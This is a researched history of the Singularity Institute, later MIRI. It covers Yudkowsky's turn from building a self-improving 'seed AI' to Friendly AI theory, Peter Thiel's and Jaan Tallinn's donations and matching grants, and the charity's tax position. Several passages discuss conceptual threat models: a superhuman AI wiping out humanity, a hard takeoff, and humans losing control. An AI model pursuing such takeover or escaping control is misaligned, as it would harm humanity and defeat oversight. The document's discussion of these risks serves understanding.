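# How Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn funded the Singularity Institute, and what happened when it turned to mathematics

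## What the Singularity Institute was before the investors came

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 20-year-old writer on artificial intelligence, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The American nonprofit has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, since January 2013. Its founders intended it to build a machine smarter than people. Within a few years Yudkowsky concluded that such a machine could wipe people out, and the institute began working on how to make one safe.

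Its main patrons included two wealthy men from the technology industry. Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who co-founded the payments company PayPal, began matching other people's gifts to the institute in December 2005. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped develop Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa, backed his first fundraising drive for the institute five years later. MIRI's page *Transparency and Financials* lists Tallinn and the foundation Thiel funds among the donors who have given at least $500,000.

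### The ideas behind the name

The Singularity is a supposed point at which machines smarter than people begin to drive technical progress, after which the future is hard to predict. The name is an analogy with the centre of a black hole, where physicists' models fail. The blog post *The Singularity Institute* (2004) reproduced a passage in which the institute argued that our model of the future fails in the same way once the future has smarter-than-human minds in it. The institute also argued that the change could feed on itself, because technology is a product of intelligence and the first smarter minds could make minds that are smarter still. A "hard takeoff" is a version of this in which a machine goes from roughly human to far superhuman ability too fast for people to react.

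The institute allowed that the smarter minds might come from enhancing human brains, or from linking brains to computers, but Yudkowsky himself favored software. His *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) proposed a "seed AI", a program that would improve its own design until it was capable enough to decide what to do next. Human programmers would only have to get the program to the stage where it could take over improving itself.

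An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A chess program is not an AGI, however well it plays. A seed AI need not start out as an AGI, but it would have to pass that level as it improved itself.

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for a superhuman AI designed so that its goals stay good for people even as it changes itself. Those changes cause most of the difficulty. An ordinary program keeps the goals its programmers wrote, but a seed AI could rewrite any part of its own code, including its goals, many times over. The programmers would need some reason to expect the last version to pursue the same goals as the first.

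### The founding and the first plan

Yudkowsky had been writing about the Singularity since he was 17. His first essay on it dates from November 1996, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the wiki Timelines, and by 1999 he was running a mailing list for people who wanted to help bring it about. In his September 2008 essay *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, reprinted on the site Read the Sequences, he wrote that his strategy from 1996 to 2000 had been to get to a superintelligence of any kind as fast as possible. He had wanted an open-source Manhattan Project that would try every approach with a chance of working, preferably all at once.

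His writing at the time fits that description. On 18 May 2000, in the email *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, he announced a long document on how to build a seed AI and told his readers that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". On 27 July, he and the Atkinses, who put up the first money, incorporated the Singularity Institute in the state of Georgia.

On an early page of its website, the institute said that minds beyond the human level would be friendly to humanity if they were built to its proposed design, and added that "if we didn't believe that, the Singularity Institute would not exist". Its best guess was that its AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, though it warned that this depended heavily on funding. The passage survives in a forum post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* (grey goo is a hypothetical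 swarm of self-copying nanomachines).

In April 2001 the institute obtained tax-exempt status as a public charity, which let American donors deduct their gifts. Yudkowsky (2001), a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, announced this on its website and wrote that the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". He added that the Singularity Institute had begun to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects. That July it launched Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI.

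### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky was confident early on because he thought a superintelligence would know what is right better than people do, and he assumed it would therefore be good. On that view, nobody had to design the machine's morals, and each year of delay meant losing a year of its benefits.

By his own account eight years later, Yudkowsky's first doubt arose when he considered what an AI would do to people if life turned out to be meaningless and there was nothing right for it to discover. In an earlier instalment of the same series at Read the Sequences, he recalls thinking of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute: "He would probably prefer not to die, even if life were meaningless." Yudkowsky did not want to taint the ethics of their cooperation, so in 2000 he began to work out how to give an AI a morality, as insurance against a case he considered unlikely.

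The insurance soon grew into a book-length project. He released a first version in April 2001 and the finished text, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in June, less than a year after the founding. He had already moved some way from the assumption that intelligence brings goodness, and the book treated whether a superhuman AI would be benevolent or malevolent as an open question. It also analysed how an AI's psychology was likely to differ from a human's.

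The plan itself changed much less. By his own account, Yudkowsky in 2001 still regarded Friendly AI as a contingency measure. He gave up the open-source Manhattan Project, but he still expected the institute to start writing code as soon as it had enough money. In the *Rearguard Action* essay he blames this on changing his mind gradually. He could concede a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, and each time he repaired the argument for the old strategy when he should have abandoned the strategy.

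He describes the full break in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a post of 25 September 2008. In 2002 he had been writing a paper on human intelligence and how natural selection produced it. Later he tried to write a science-fiction story about a mindless physical effect that forced certain outcomes. That gave him a third case to compare with human intelligence and natural selection, and he saw that all three squeeze the future into a narrow region of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimisation process.

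In this view, an intelligence combines a model, which links possible actions to possible outcomes, with a utility function, which scores those outcomes. It steers towards whatever scores highest, and it works equally well whether the scoring rule is good or terrible. Yudkowsky re-examined his 1997 AI design with this in mind and concluded that it would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". Roughly, it would have turned everything within its reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

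The dates are uncertain. Yudkowsky warned in the same post that he was not sure of the order of events, let alone the years, and that people who had been present had already corrected him once. A commenter under the post placed most of the change about a year earlier and remembered feeling intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out. Dated documents show that Friendly AI was central to his work by the spring of 2001, so the usual story that he changed his mind within about a year is right about his view of the danger. But he seems to have decided to stop and solve friendliness first in late 2002 or later, which fits with the institute cancelling Flare in 2003. He had postponed building an AI but not given it up, and in April 2003 he was still telling a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers".

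*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's main paper of 2004, proposes that a Friendly AI should aim, very roughly, at whatever people would want if they were better informed and free of the failings they would rather not have. By then he had stopped assuming that the machine would find the right aim by itself.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, summarized the new plan in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from September 2008, as finding an extremely robust solution to the Friendly AI problem and only then building a powerful AGI. Legg thought this was risky. He argued that anyone who worked on friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and that the work would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. A small group that took on the harder version of the problem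 would then finish second and have no effect on what happened.

Yudkowsky replied that friendliness is AGI research with the unstable designs ruled out, not a module that someone can add to a finished machine. In his view, the people rushing ahead had not understood even the basic problems he had already worked through. He had less to say about the race itself. He advised researchers to ignore their rivals and the time pressure, because otherwise they would never see what solving the problem required. That may be good advice for a researcher, but it doesn't answer Legg's point about timing.

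In 2000, donors to the institute were paying towards a machine that might arrive by 2010. The change meant that in 2004 they were paying for theory, with no delivery date.

### The purpose on the tax returns

Every year the institute had to state its purpose on Form 990, the public return that American nonprofits file with the tax authority. It had changed the wording three times by 2013. Timelines quotes each version from the returns.

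| First used for | Kept until | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007 | 2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence"; also to support research and foster a research community |
| 2010 | 2012 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence"; also to foster a research community and improve humanity's chances of "surviving future technological advances" |
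| 2013 | at least 2015 | "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact", by research, raising awareness and advice; also, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals" |

The word "Friendly" in the first row is weak evidence about the founders' aims in July 2000. A charity fills in its return after the year ends, and by then Yudkowsky was working on *Creating Friendly AI*. The returns also lag behind his thinking. Through 2006 the institute kept declaring that it would "create" an AI, several years after he had decided he did not yet know how to build one safely. The word "theory" does not appear until 2010.

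The institute's stated purpose always included building an AI, but in 2013 this moved to the end of the list, after the words "as necessary". Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research*, an online profile of the charity, repeats the 2013 text word for word, including the misprint "leasers" for "leaders", so the institute had probably been copying it from one return to the next.

### The institute in 2005

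The institute had few people when it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area on 2 February 2005. In March 2004 it had appointed Tyler Emerson executive director, a job that included raising money. In April it had made Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, its advocacy director. Yudkowsky was its research fellow.

The institute also had little money. In the May 2004 issue of its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice*, it appealed for a matching grant, under which large donors would match other people's gifts dollar for dollar, up to $10,000. It was still looking for these large donors, the first of whom, Jason Joachim, had pledged $2,000. All the proceeds were to go towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. Brandon Reinhart reviewed the institute's returns from 2002 onwards in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) and found that it had about $32,000 at the end of 2004. It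 paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2005.

In 2005, Yudkowsky published an essay on what makes a good explanation and wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic collection published in 2008. The institute gave presentations on AI and existential risk, meaning risk to the survival of humanity, at Stanford University and at two gatherings of futurists. An encyclopedia article reposted on a blog that November, *Yudkowsky* (2005), describes the institute's goal as developing a theory of Friendly AI and implementing it as software.

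The institute's finances had improved somewhat by the end of 2005, though the size of the improvement differs between its returns. Its 2005 figures imply that it ended the year with $165,284, but it reported starting 2006 with $95,105. Reinhart suspected that the institute had left some programme spending out of its 2005 accounts, which would make the lower figure correct. Thiel had offered on 20 December to match other donors' gifts.

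## How Thiel's matching grants worked and how much he gave

Peter Thiel met Eliezer Yudkowsky at a dinner in 2005. Thiel had made tens of millions of dollars when eBay bought PayPal three years earlier, and he was running the hedge fund Clarium Capital. The Singularity Institute had recently moved to the Bay Area and was looking for large donors. By December, Thiel had agreed to give $100,000 if other people gave the same amount.

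### The first drive

The institute's appeal, called the Singularity Challenge, ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. Thiel promised to match other people's gifts dollar for dollar, paying up to $100,000 himself.

According to Timelines, other donors gave enough to use up the whole match, and *Singularity Institute* (2011), an encyclopedia article reposted on a blog, puts the total at $200,000. The institute said it would spend the money on more full-time staff, another research fellow and the first Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford University.

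This was a lot of money for the institute. In May 2004 it had been looking for donors to back a $10,000 match, and an appeal from July to October that year had raised $35,000. The new drive raised nearly six times as much in two months, which was about twice what the institute had at the start of 2006.

On 13 February 2006, six days before the drive closed, Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors. Advisors mostly lend a charity their names and opinions while its directors govern it, so the seat gave him no legal control over how the institute spent his money, but his name was valuable in itself. That spring, *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, described how the institute had progressed under Emerson from a "force-of-will personal venture" and now had Thiel "as an advisor and patron".

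Thiel also helped in ways that wouldn't appear on a tax return. The second Singularity Summit, in September 2007, opened with a party for about 100 guests at his San Francisco home, according to Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*.

Thiel also used matching grants for other causes. In September 2006 he pledged $3.5 million, largely as a match, to anti-ageing research through the Methuselah Foundation. That was 35 times his first offer to the Singularity Institute. In February 2010 he offered $100,000 in matching funds to the Seasteading Institute, which aims to found self-governing communities at sea, on top of an outright grant of $250,000.

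### The 2007 challenge

In May 2007 the institute announced a second drive, the $400,000 Matching Challenge. Sources disagree about Thiel's part in it. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* described the challenge as "backed by" Thiel. Later accounts usually say that he supplied half of the matching funds, which would be $200,000. But *SIAI*, Reinhart's review of the institute's tax filings, reports only $125,000 from him that year.

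The text of the appeal explains part of the difference. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) called the challenge "funded by Peter Thiel", but the passage it reproduced from the institute thanked several "matching fund donors". It also quoted an unnamed backer who had pledged $200,000 and would add another $50,000 if half of the challenge was matched in the first 45 days. The backer was probably Thiel, since the sum agrees with the later accounts, and if so, he never promised the whole $400,000.

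That still leaves $75,000 of his pledge missing from the filings. The simplest explanation is that other donors did not give enough for Thiel to owe the full amount of his matching pledge. The filings offer some support for this. Reinhart found two other large gifts in 2007, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell, and says that these and Thiel's, $323,000 in all, made up most of the year's donations. If so, total donations were below $646,000, whereas the drive alone would have brought in $800,000 if the backers had put up $400,000 and other donors had matched all of it.

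But the $400,000 target may have included the match. Sources call the first drive both a $100,000 challenge and a $200,000 challenge, depending on whether they count Thiel's half. If the target did include the match, his $200,000 could have been the entire match, and the drive could have succeeded within the year's income. Thiel might have paid the remaining $75,000 in 2008, or made a second gift missing from Reinhart's list of big donors, which Reinhart warns is not exhaustive.

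 The $125,000 is the only payment the filings show, so it is the safer figure for what he gave.

### What Thiel gave up to 2012

In a February 2011 interview, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked the institute's staff about its finances. They told him that it had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. That would put his share between 36% and 50%.

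The staff's total was probably too low. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, emailed Karnofsky afterwards to say that the institute had taken in $631,794 in 2009 and would report more for 2010. The two sides did not correct the other numbers because they had agreed to publish them as rough estimates. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists revenue of $914,898 for 2010, including $756,002 in donations. If all of Thiel's $250,000 arrived in that calendar year, it made up a third of the donations and 27% of the revenue, and would have covered 39% of the year's spending.

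Going by Reinhart's figures, Thiel gave between 19% and 39% of the institute's donations in 2007. The institute had grown a good deal by 2010, but it was not clearly less dependent on him.

Late in 2010 Thiel tried to bring in other rich donors. He invited them to the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco to hear five-minute talks from eight nonprofits, including the Singularity Institute, the Foresight Institute and the X Prize Foundation. His foundation offered to match whatever the guests gave before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per guest for each nonprofit. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* estimated that 200 people attended. At that attendance, the foundation would have paid at most $1.6 million, including at most $200,000 to the Singularity Institute.

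| When | What Thiel offered | What he gave | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 | A match of up to $100,000 | $100,000 | Timelines |
| From May 2007 | Probably a match of up to $200,000 | $125,000 | The institute's filings, in *SIAI* |
| About February 2010 to February 2011 | No known conditions | $250,000 | Staff estimate given to Karnofsky |
| Late 2010 | A match of up to $1,000 per guest | Unknown, at most about $200,000 | Guest count in Xconomy |

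The first three gifts add up to $475,000, which is a minimum because it leaves out whatever Thiel gave in 2008, 2009, 2011 and 2012. Adding the last row could count some money twice, because the $250,000 may already include part of the money from the 2010 event. MIRI later credited his foundation with more than $1.6 million in all, including gifts made after 2012.

The ProPublica data give the institute's total donations for 2011 ($664,211) and 2012 ($1,006,055) but do not break them down by donor. Another $250,000 from Thiel would have been 38% of the 2011 total or 25% of the 2012 total.

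By then, other people were funding the institute's matching grants. Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans, a long-time donor, put up $125,000 for the drive that began in December 2010. In the summer of 2011, about twenty backers, including Zahra, Cartmell and Luke Nosek, funded another $125,000 match. Nosek had co-founded PayPal with Thiel and was a partner in his venture capital firm, Founders Fund. Thiel was not listed as a backer, though that summer's appeal quoted him as a donor. The appeal *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* (2012) offered a match of up to $115,000.

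### Why a charity with a rich patron needs small donors

Before Reinhart read the tax returns, he had predicted that the institute lived on small gifts from enthusiasts. He found that Thiel and several other big donors supplied most of its revenue, and that it didn't have enough money on hand to run for a year at its current rate of spending, so losing one of those donors would have hurt it.

The institute also had a tax reason to want small donors. An American charity is either a public charity or a private foundation, and a private foundation typically gets its money from one family or company. Its donors face lower limits on what they can deduct, and it pays a tax on its investment income. If another private foundation gives it a grant, that foundation has to monitor how it spends the money. This would have been a nuisance for Thiel, who had his own foundation.

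To remain a public charity, an organisation like the institute normally has to pass the public support test, which requires at least one third of its support over five years to come from the public. Each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the total, though gifts from government bodies and most other public charities count in full. Ticket sales are excluded from the calculation, so a successful Singularity Summit could not make up for a shortage of small gifts.

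A hypothetical charity has received $2,000,000 over five years. One patron gave $1,000,000, two other donors gave $250,000 each, and small donors gave $500,000. The 2% limit is $40,000 per donor, so only $120,000 of the three large donors' $1,500,000 counts. The small donors' money counts in full, as long as none of them gave more than $40,000. Public support is therefore $620,000, or 31%, and the charity fails the test.

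Its next gifts can help or hurt, depending on who makes them:

| Next gift | Total support | 2% limit | Public support | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000,000 | $40,000 | $620,000 | 31.0% |
| $100,000 from small donors | $2,100,000 | $42,000 | $726,000 | 34.6% |
| $100,000 from the patron | $2,100,000 | $42,000 | $626,000 | 29.8% |
| $100,000 from small donors, matched by the patron | $2,200,000 | $44,000 | $732,000 | 33.3% |

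The patron's extra $100,000 leaves the charity further from passing, because it raises the total much more than the part that counts. The same sum from small donors can be enough for it to pass. The matched gift brings in twice as much money and still improves the charity's position, though it leaves the part that counts about $1,300 short of one third of the total. If the patron had given the whole $200,000, the share would have dropped to 28.7%. A match is therefore a convenient way for a large donor to keep giving, since other people give an equal amount.

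A charity that gets less than one-third of its support from the public can remain a public charity if it gets at least 10% and shows that it is set up to attract money from the public and keeps trying to do so. The tax authority also considers other circumstances, such as whether the charity's board represents the public or a few donors. The invented charity gets well over 10% of its support from the public, but it would have to persuade the tax authority that it qualifies, whereas the one-third test requires only a calculation.

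The institute explained all this to its donors. During the summer drive of 2011, a supporter reposted a passage in which the institute said it was "running short on public support" and asked people not to think that small donations didn't matter. The shortage may have been a few years old by then, because the passage refers to a four-year period, which the tax authority had changed to five years in 2008.

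At the time of the GiveWell interview, the staff had no immediate plans for spending more money, though they wanted a small surplus in case they met someone worth hiring. The institute still sought very small gifts. In a comment under Reinhart's review, Louie Helm offered to coordinate volunteer fundraisers and urged readers to give through the institute's Facebook page, which had raised $9,606. He thought it "wouldn't hurt to look more respectable" on public fundraising sites.

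The institute even asked for $1 gifts. The post *singularity institute featured on philanthroper* promoted the appeal, which ran on a site that used a special payment service because PayPal and the credit card processors charged too much on such small sums. These gifts could hardly have changed the result of the one-third test, which depends on the amount given rather than the number of donors. They would have been more useful as publicity, or as evidence for the 10% test that the institute was seeking broad public support.

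### Whether matching brings in more money

The economists Dean Karlan and John List tested matching in a field experiment, published as *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007). They worked with a liberal American nonprofit that was writing to about 50,000 of its past donors in 2005. A third of the donors, chosen at random, received an ordinary appeal. The others received the same letter with an offer to add one, two or three dollars for each dollar they gave.

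The matching offer raised the share of people who gave from 1.8% to 2.2%. The average amount raised per letter, excluding the match, rose 19%, from 81 cents to 97 cents. More generous matches raised no more than a one-to-one match. Karlan and List found most of the effect in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 and little elsewhere.

If the 19% increase held for Thiel's first drive, about $16,000 of the $100,000 from other donors was due to his offer, and they would have given the other $84,000 anyway. This estimate is rough because Karlan and List studied letters to past donors whose gifts averaged around $45, while the institute was running a two-month public campaign with a new and famous patron. One donor to the institute's summer drive in 2011 gave $5,100, the whole balance of a bank account.

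A match doubles the effect of a donor's gift, as fundraisers claim, only if the patron would otherwise have kept the money or given it to something less useful. If the patron would have given the same amount anyway, a $50 gift adds $50.

Some of the institute's supporters raised this objection in 2011. One asked whether the backers of the summer match had signed a binding agreement to spend the money on a giant party if nobody else gave. Another, who had $1,100 to spare, promised to make that sum truly depend on what others gave. If the drive reached 80% of its target, the institute would get 80% of the $1,100, and the rest would go on a party.

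It's unclear how strictly Thiel enforced his conditions. The first drive reached its limit, so we don't know what he would have done if it had fallen short. If he paid only $125,000 in 2007 because other donors gave too little, he held the institute to the terms. But the staff mentioned no conditions on the $250,000 he gave around 2010, which suggests he was willing to give without a match. The institute also could not count on filling every drive. Near the end of 2011, a supporter posted a reminder titled *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*.

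A patron can also encourage other donors just by giving first. Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul compared this approach with matching in *Matched Fundraising* (2011), an experiment with letters to people who regularly attended the Bavarian State Opera. Some letters announced that a donor had already given €60,000, and others offered to use the donor's money as a match. People gave more, on average, when told only about the large gift. The institute might therefore have raised more from small donors in 2006 by announcing a $100,000 gift from Thiel and asking them to add to it.

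## What Thiel said he was backing in the 2000s, and what the money paid for

When the Singularity Institute announced its $400,000 challenge in May 2007, it told donors that their money would pay for research. A reader called Tyler, presumably the executive director Tyler Emerson, wrote to Boing Boing that the drive would fund a "long-term research program to develop safe, stable self-improving systems". The institute stated much the same aim on its tax return for that year.

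A donor could have taken this to mean that the institute was about to write a self-improving system, which Yudkowsky had called a seed AI in 2000. It could also have meant a programme of theoretical research, since by 2007 Yudkowsky thought the theory had to come first. Tyler's message gave no date and did not list what the $400,000 would buy.

### Ben Goertzel and OpenCog

In the same year the institute gave the title of director of research to Ben Goertzel, who did want to write the program. He ran Novamente, a company that was trying to build an AGI. In 2008 the institute made a grant to start OpenCog, an open-source project with the same goal, and Novamente donated code and designs it had been developing since 2001. According to Timelines, 11 interns worked on OpenCog that summer with money from Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to write open-source software.

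Goertzel's job at the institute was smaller than his title suggested. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, a 2010 post on his blog, he wrote that OpenCog was the only research he had ever directed there. Other people ran the rest, and there was talk of working in a more unified way, but it never happened. He still called the institute's support "instrumental in getting OpenCog off the ground", though he didn't say how much money it had given.

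The arrangement faded after Emerson left in early 2009 and Michael Vassar took over as president. The institute decided that OpenCog was no longer within its focus, and in 2010 Goertzel gave up the title and stayed on as an advisor. People at the institute later played the episode down. One of them wrote that Goertzel had never drawn a salary and had long opposed the institute's ideas, and blamed the arrangement on a mistake by Emerson. It was apparently meant to make the institute more credible by giving it a professor and some working code. The same insider wrote that neither changed anything, and that only having famous people attached, such as Thiel, seemed to help.

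Goertzel's post also explains why the two sides could not have worked together for long. What he called the "Scary Idea" is the claim that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety will probably end the human race. He had not found a clear argument for it anywhere, so he put one together from things he had heard people at the institute say:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not care about people.
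- Human values are fragile, so an AGI with values roughly like ours could soon drift into something with no respect for them.
- Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably Friendly design will probably go badly for us.

Goertzel found the first of these reasonably plausible and doubted the other three. He thought human values were robust, since they have changed a lot over history and already take many forms. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but only after some system had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a clever human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He also doubted that anyone could prove a real AGI safe. A proof would rest on current physics, which may change, and on an exact definition of "safe",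 which nobody has. He had sketched a design that might allow such a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

Goertzel's alternative was to build early systems such as artificial toddlers and video game characters, study how they behave, and work out a theory of AGI ethics from the results. Whether this is sensible depends mostly on his point about gradual improvement, because researchers would get years of warning from the toddlers only if machines improved slowly. If the improvement were sudden, the toddlers themselves would be the danger, and Goertzel admitted that he could not confidently estimate the probability of such a hard takeoff.

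So for about a year the institute was helping to build an AGI by a method that its founder thought might kill everyone. A donor who gave in 2007 because he wanted an AGI built had some reason to be pleased with OpenCog, unlike one who wanted safety first.

### What Thiel said in 2007

It isn't obvious what Thiel wanted his donations to achieve. He might have wanted to get an AGI built, to make sure that whoever built one did so safely, or to promote much faster technical progress of every kind. These aims overlap, but they would lead a donor to fund different things. Even without his later recollections, his public remarks from the time provide a fair amount of evidence.

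The earliest statements come from September 2007, when the institute held its second Summit. In *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, a preview for the San Francisco Chronicle, Abate (2007) asked Thiel why society should take AI seriously after its promoters had oversold it. "The pendulum has swung too far, and people now underestimate it," Thiel replied, citing recent advances in hardware, software, cognitive science and networks. He also said that people could use any invention for good or evil, and that AI might serve an Orwellian state or bring more accountability and transparency.

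That is a worry about who will own the technology. Thiel did not mention Yudkowsky's worry, which was that a machine could wipe people out even if its makers meant well.

In his talk at the Summit, Thiel treated the Singularity as an investment problem. Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017) recounts from the video his argument that the only real choice was to bet on the Singularity succeeding wildly. He joked that someone who predicts the end of the world will not make much money even if he is right. This is sound advice for a hedge fund, because nobody can collect on a bet that civilisation will end, but it has no bearing on how much to give a charity that is trying to prevent that.

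Between sessions, Ronald Bailey of Reason asked Thiel why he supported the institute. Thiel called it "a group of really smart people working on an important problem." He said he wanted to pay for things that would benefit everybody but that no market would supply, because the benefits were spread thinly or lay 20, 30 or 40 years away. In his view, companies could not wait that long, and governments and universities found such work too unconventional. He called the institute "a great example" and said that research on radical life extension was similarly underfunded.

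Thiel did not say in that answer what the institute would produce. When Bailey then asked what he hoped to get out of the research, Thiel mentioned living longer and "making sure the technology arc is positive rather than negative". This was the closest he came in the interview to describing the institute's work on safety.

He said much more about speed. Bill Joy, a former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had argued that people should give up developing AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology because they were too dangerous. Thiel called this "not even wrong". He argued that if virtuous people gave up the technologies, evil people would develop them, and that only a totalitarian world state could stop everyone. He expected free countries to develop them more benignly, so he thought the best course was to "just hit the accelerator really hard".

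This argument includes a case for safety. If either a careful builder or a reckless one will get there first, it is better for the careful one to do so, and the institute itself hoped that a Friendly AI would come before any other kind. But Thiel's version works only if a builder's good intentions are enough. Yudkowsky had concluded that they were not, and that until somebody solved the problem of a machine's goals, a well-meaning team that hurried was about as dangerous as any other. Pushing the accelerator "really hard" leaves less time to solve that problem.

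Thiel was also not committed to AI in particular. He told Bailey that a Singularity might come from computers, enhanced human brains, biotechnology or nanotechnology, and that it was very hard to know which trend would dominate. He thought that if chips stopped improving, AI might be delayed by centuries. He declined to give a probability for any kind of Singularity. He said that people in the early 20th century could not have given a probability for a communist revolution either, but would have been right to worry about one.

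Thiel's gifts to anti-ageing research and seasteading suggest the same breadth. They had nothing to do with AI, but they fit his rule about distant and unpopular projects. They also fit his politics, since he complained in the interview that government interference was slowing technology down. The institute shared people with these causes too. Aubrey de Grey, the best-known advocate of research to end ageing, appeared in the video that went out with the 2007 appeal and spoke at the Summit.

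### What he said in 2009 and 2012

The Summit moved to New York in October 2009, where Thiel appeared on a panel with Yudkowsky and de Grey. Vassar, the moderator, asked them when they had each realised that they wanted to change the world. The New Atlantis (2009), whose blogger was unimpressed by most of the proceedings, reported that Thiel said he had wanted to be an entrepreneur from a young age, and that once he found out about the Singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

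He did not say from what, but a talk he had given at the same Summit comes close to an answer. He read out a list of possible worries and asked the audience to raise their hands. The blogger from The New Atlantis estimated that about 10% were worried that robots would kill people, 15% that a totalitarian state would use technology to oppress them, and 30% that biotechnology would run out of control. Another 30% were worried that the Singularity would take too long, which drew laughter and applause. Thiel said this last scenario was perhaps the most dangerous.

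Thiel reasoned that a society that borrows heavily is counting on growth, because every loan is a claim on future income. If the growth doesn't come, borrowers cannot repay and there is a credit crisis. He argued that the crash of the previous year had been a crisis of technology, because American real wages had not risen since 1973 while debts had. He concluded that global stability depended on a "Good Singularity" that would restore growth. When the blogger asked what would happen when growth reached its limits, Thiel conceded that there might be another collapse and said that we would have to deal with it then.

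The word "Good" suggests that he had not forgotten about safety. But he told the audience that delay was the greater danger, at a conference run by a charity whose founder thought AI might arrive before anyone knew how to control it.

By 2012 Thiel could state the institute's argument well. He taught a course on startups at Stanford that spring, and one of his students, Blake Masters, wrote it up in *Notes Essays* (2012). These are notes, not a transcript, so the wording may be Masters's. In the class on AI, Thiel said that the range of possible machine minds is far larger than the range of human ones, and that people wrongly picture an AI as slightly cleverer than Einstein when it might be unfathomably cleverer.

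He then contrasted two views of machines. David Ricardo, the 19th-century economist, showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, which suggests that people and computers can divide the work between them. The Luddites thought people should break the machines first. Thiel mostly sided with Ricardo but thought the argument might fail in an extreme case. Humans don't trade with monkeys or mice, and an AI 3,000 times better than us at everything might have no reason to trade with us. Most technology gives people steadily more control over the world. With AI, he said, control might grow until the machine becomes superhuman, and then "we lose control altogether".

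This is much closer to Yudkowsky's view than anything Thiel had said in 2007. The next part of the class was about how to make money from AI. Thiel listed the advantages of working on it: engineers have more freedom than in biology, few people are trying, and nobody regulates it. The notes mention the lack of regulation only as an opportunity. A new drug, he said, took ten years and $1.3 billion, whereas anyone could work on AI in a basement.

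His guests that day included Scott Brown, a co-founder of Vicarious, a startup trying to build AI based on the principles of the human brain. Thiel asked him and another founder, Eric Jonas, how dangerous the technology was. Brown said his company should treat its work with the same reverence as bombs or super-viruses, but he thought a hard takeoff unlikely. Jonas said he spent more time worrying about cash flow. Thiel summed up, "So you're both thinking it will all fundamentally work out."

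Readers of the forum LessWrong noticed in *Peter Thiel's AGI discussion in his startups class Stanford* that Thiel had invested in Vicarious. One thought he was hedging his bets, and that it was at the very least inconsistent to fund both the institute and a company racing to build what the institute feared. Another defended him, arguing that an investor who knows little about which approach will work can reasonably spread his money at first, then put later money where early results suggest it will do the most good. That defence works for a portfolio of companies but is weaker here, because if Yudkowsky was right, those results might come too late to use.

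Thiel invited Vassar and de Grey to the last class, which Masters titled "Stagnation or Singularity?" The title fits what Thiel had told the Summit in 2009, that the alternative to a Singularity was an economy that had stopped growing.

Thiel's remarks from these years suggest that he mainly wanted to promote technology. He was also interested in safety, more clearly by 2012, but he tended to treat it as one of several reasons to press ahead with technology. There is little sign that he wanted the institute itself to build an AGI.

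### What the institute bought

The Singularity Summit suited Thiel's aim of changing how people thought about the future. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists Thiel, the institute and the inventor Ray Kurzweil among the event's founders, and describes a two-day event with about 25 speakers on subjects from AI to regenerative medicine. More than 700 people were due to attend in 2007.

That year's Summit cost $101,577, as Reinhart found in *SIAI*. The institute did not charge for admission or take sponsors until 2008, so donations had to cover it. Nobody can say which donor's money went where, but the conference cost about four-fifths of the $125,000 Thiel gave for 2007, a year when the institute was raising money for research.

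The Summit's costs rose every year, but so did its income from tickets and sponsors. In 2009 a weekend ticket cost $498 and more than 800 people came, according to Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009). The conference made a surplus in 2010. Reinhart, who had expected it to lose money, considered it the institute's clearest success.

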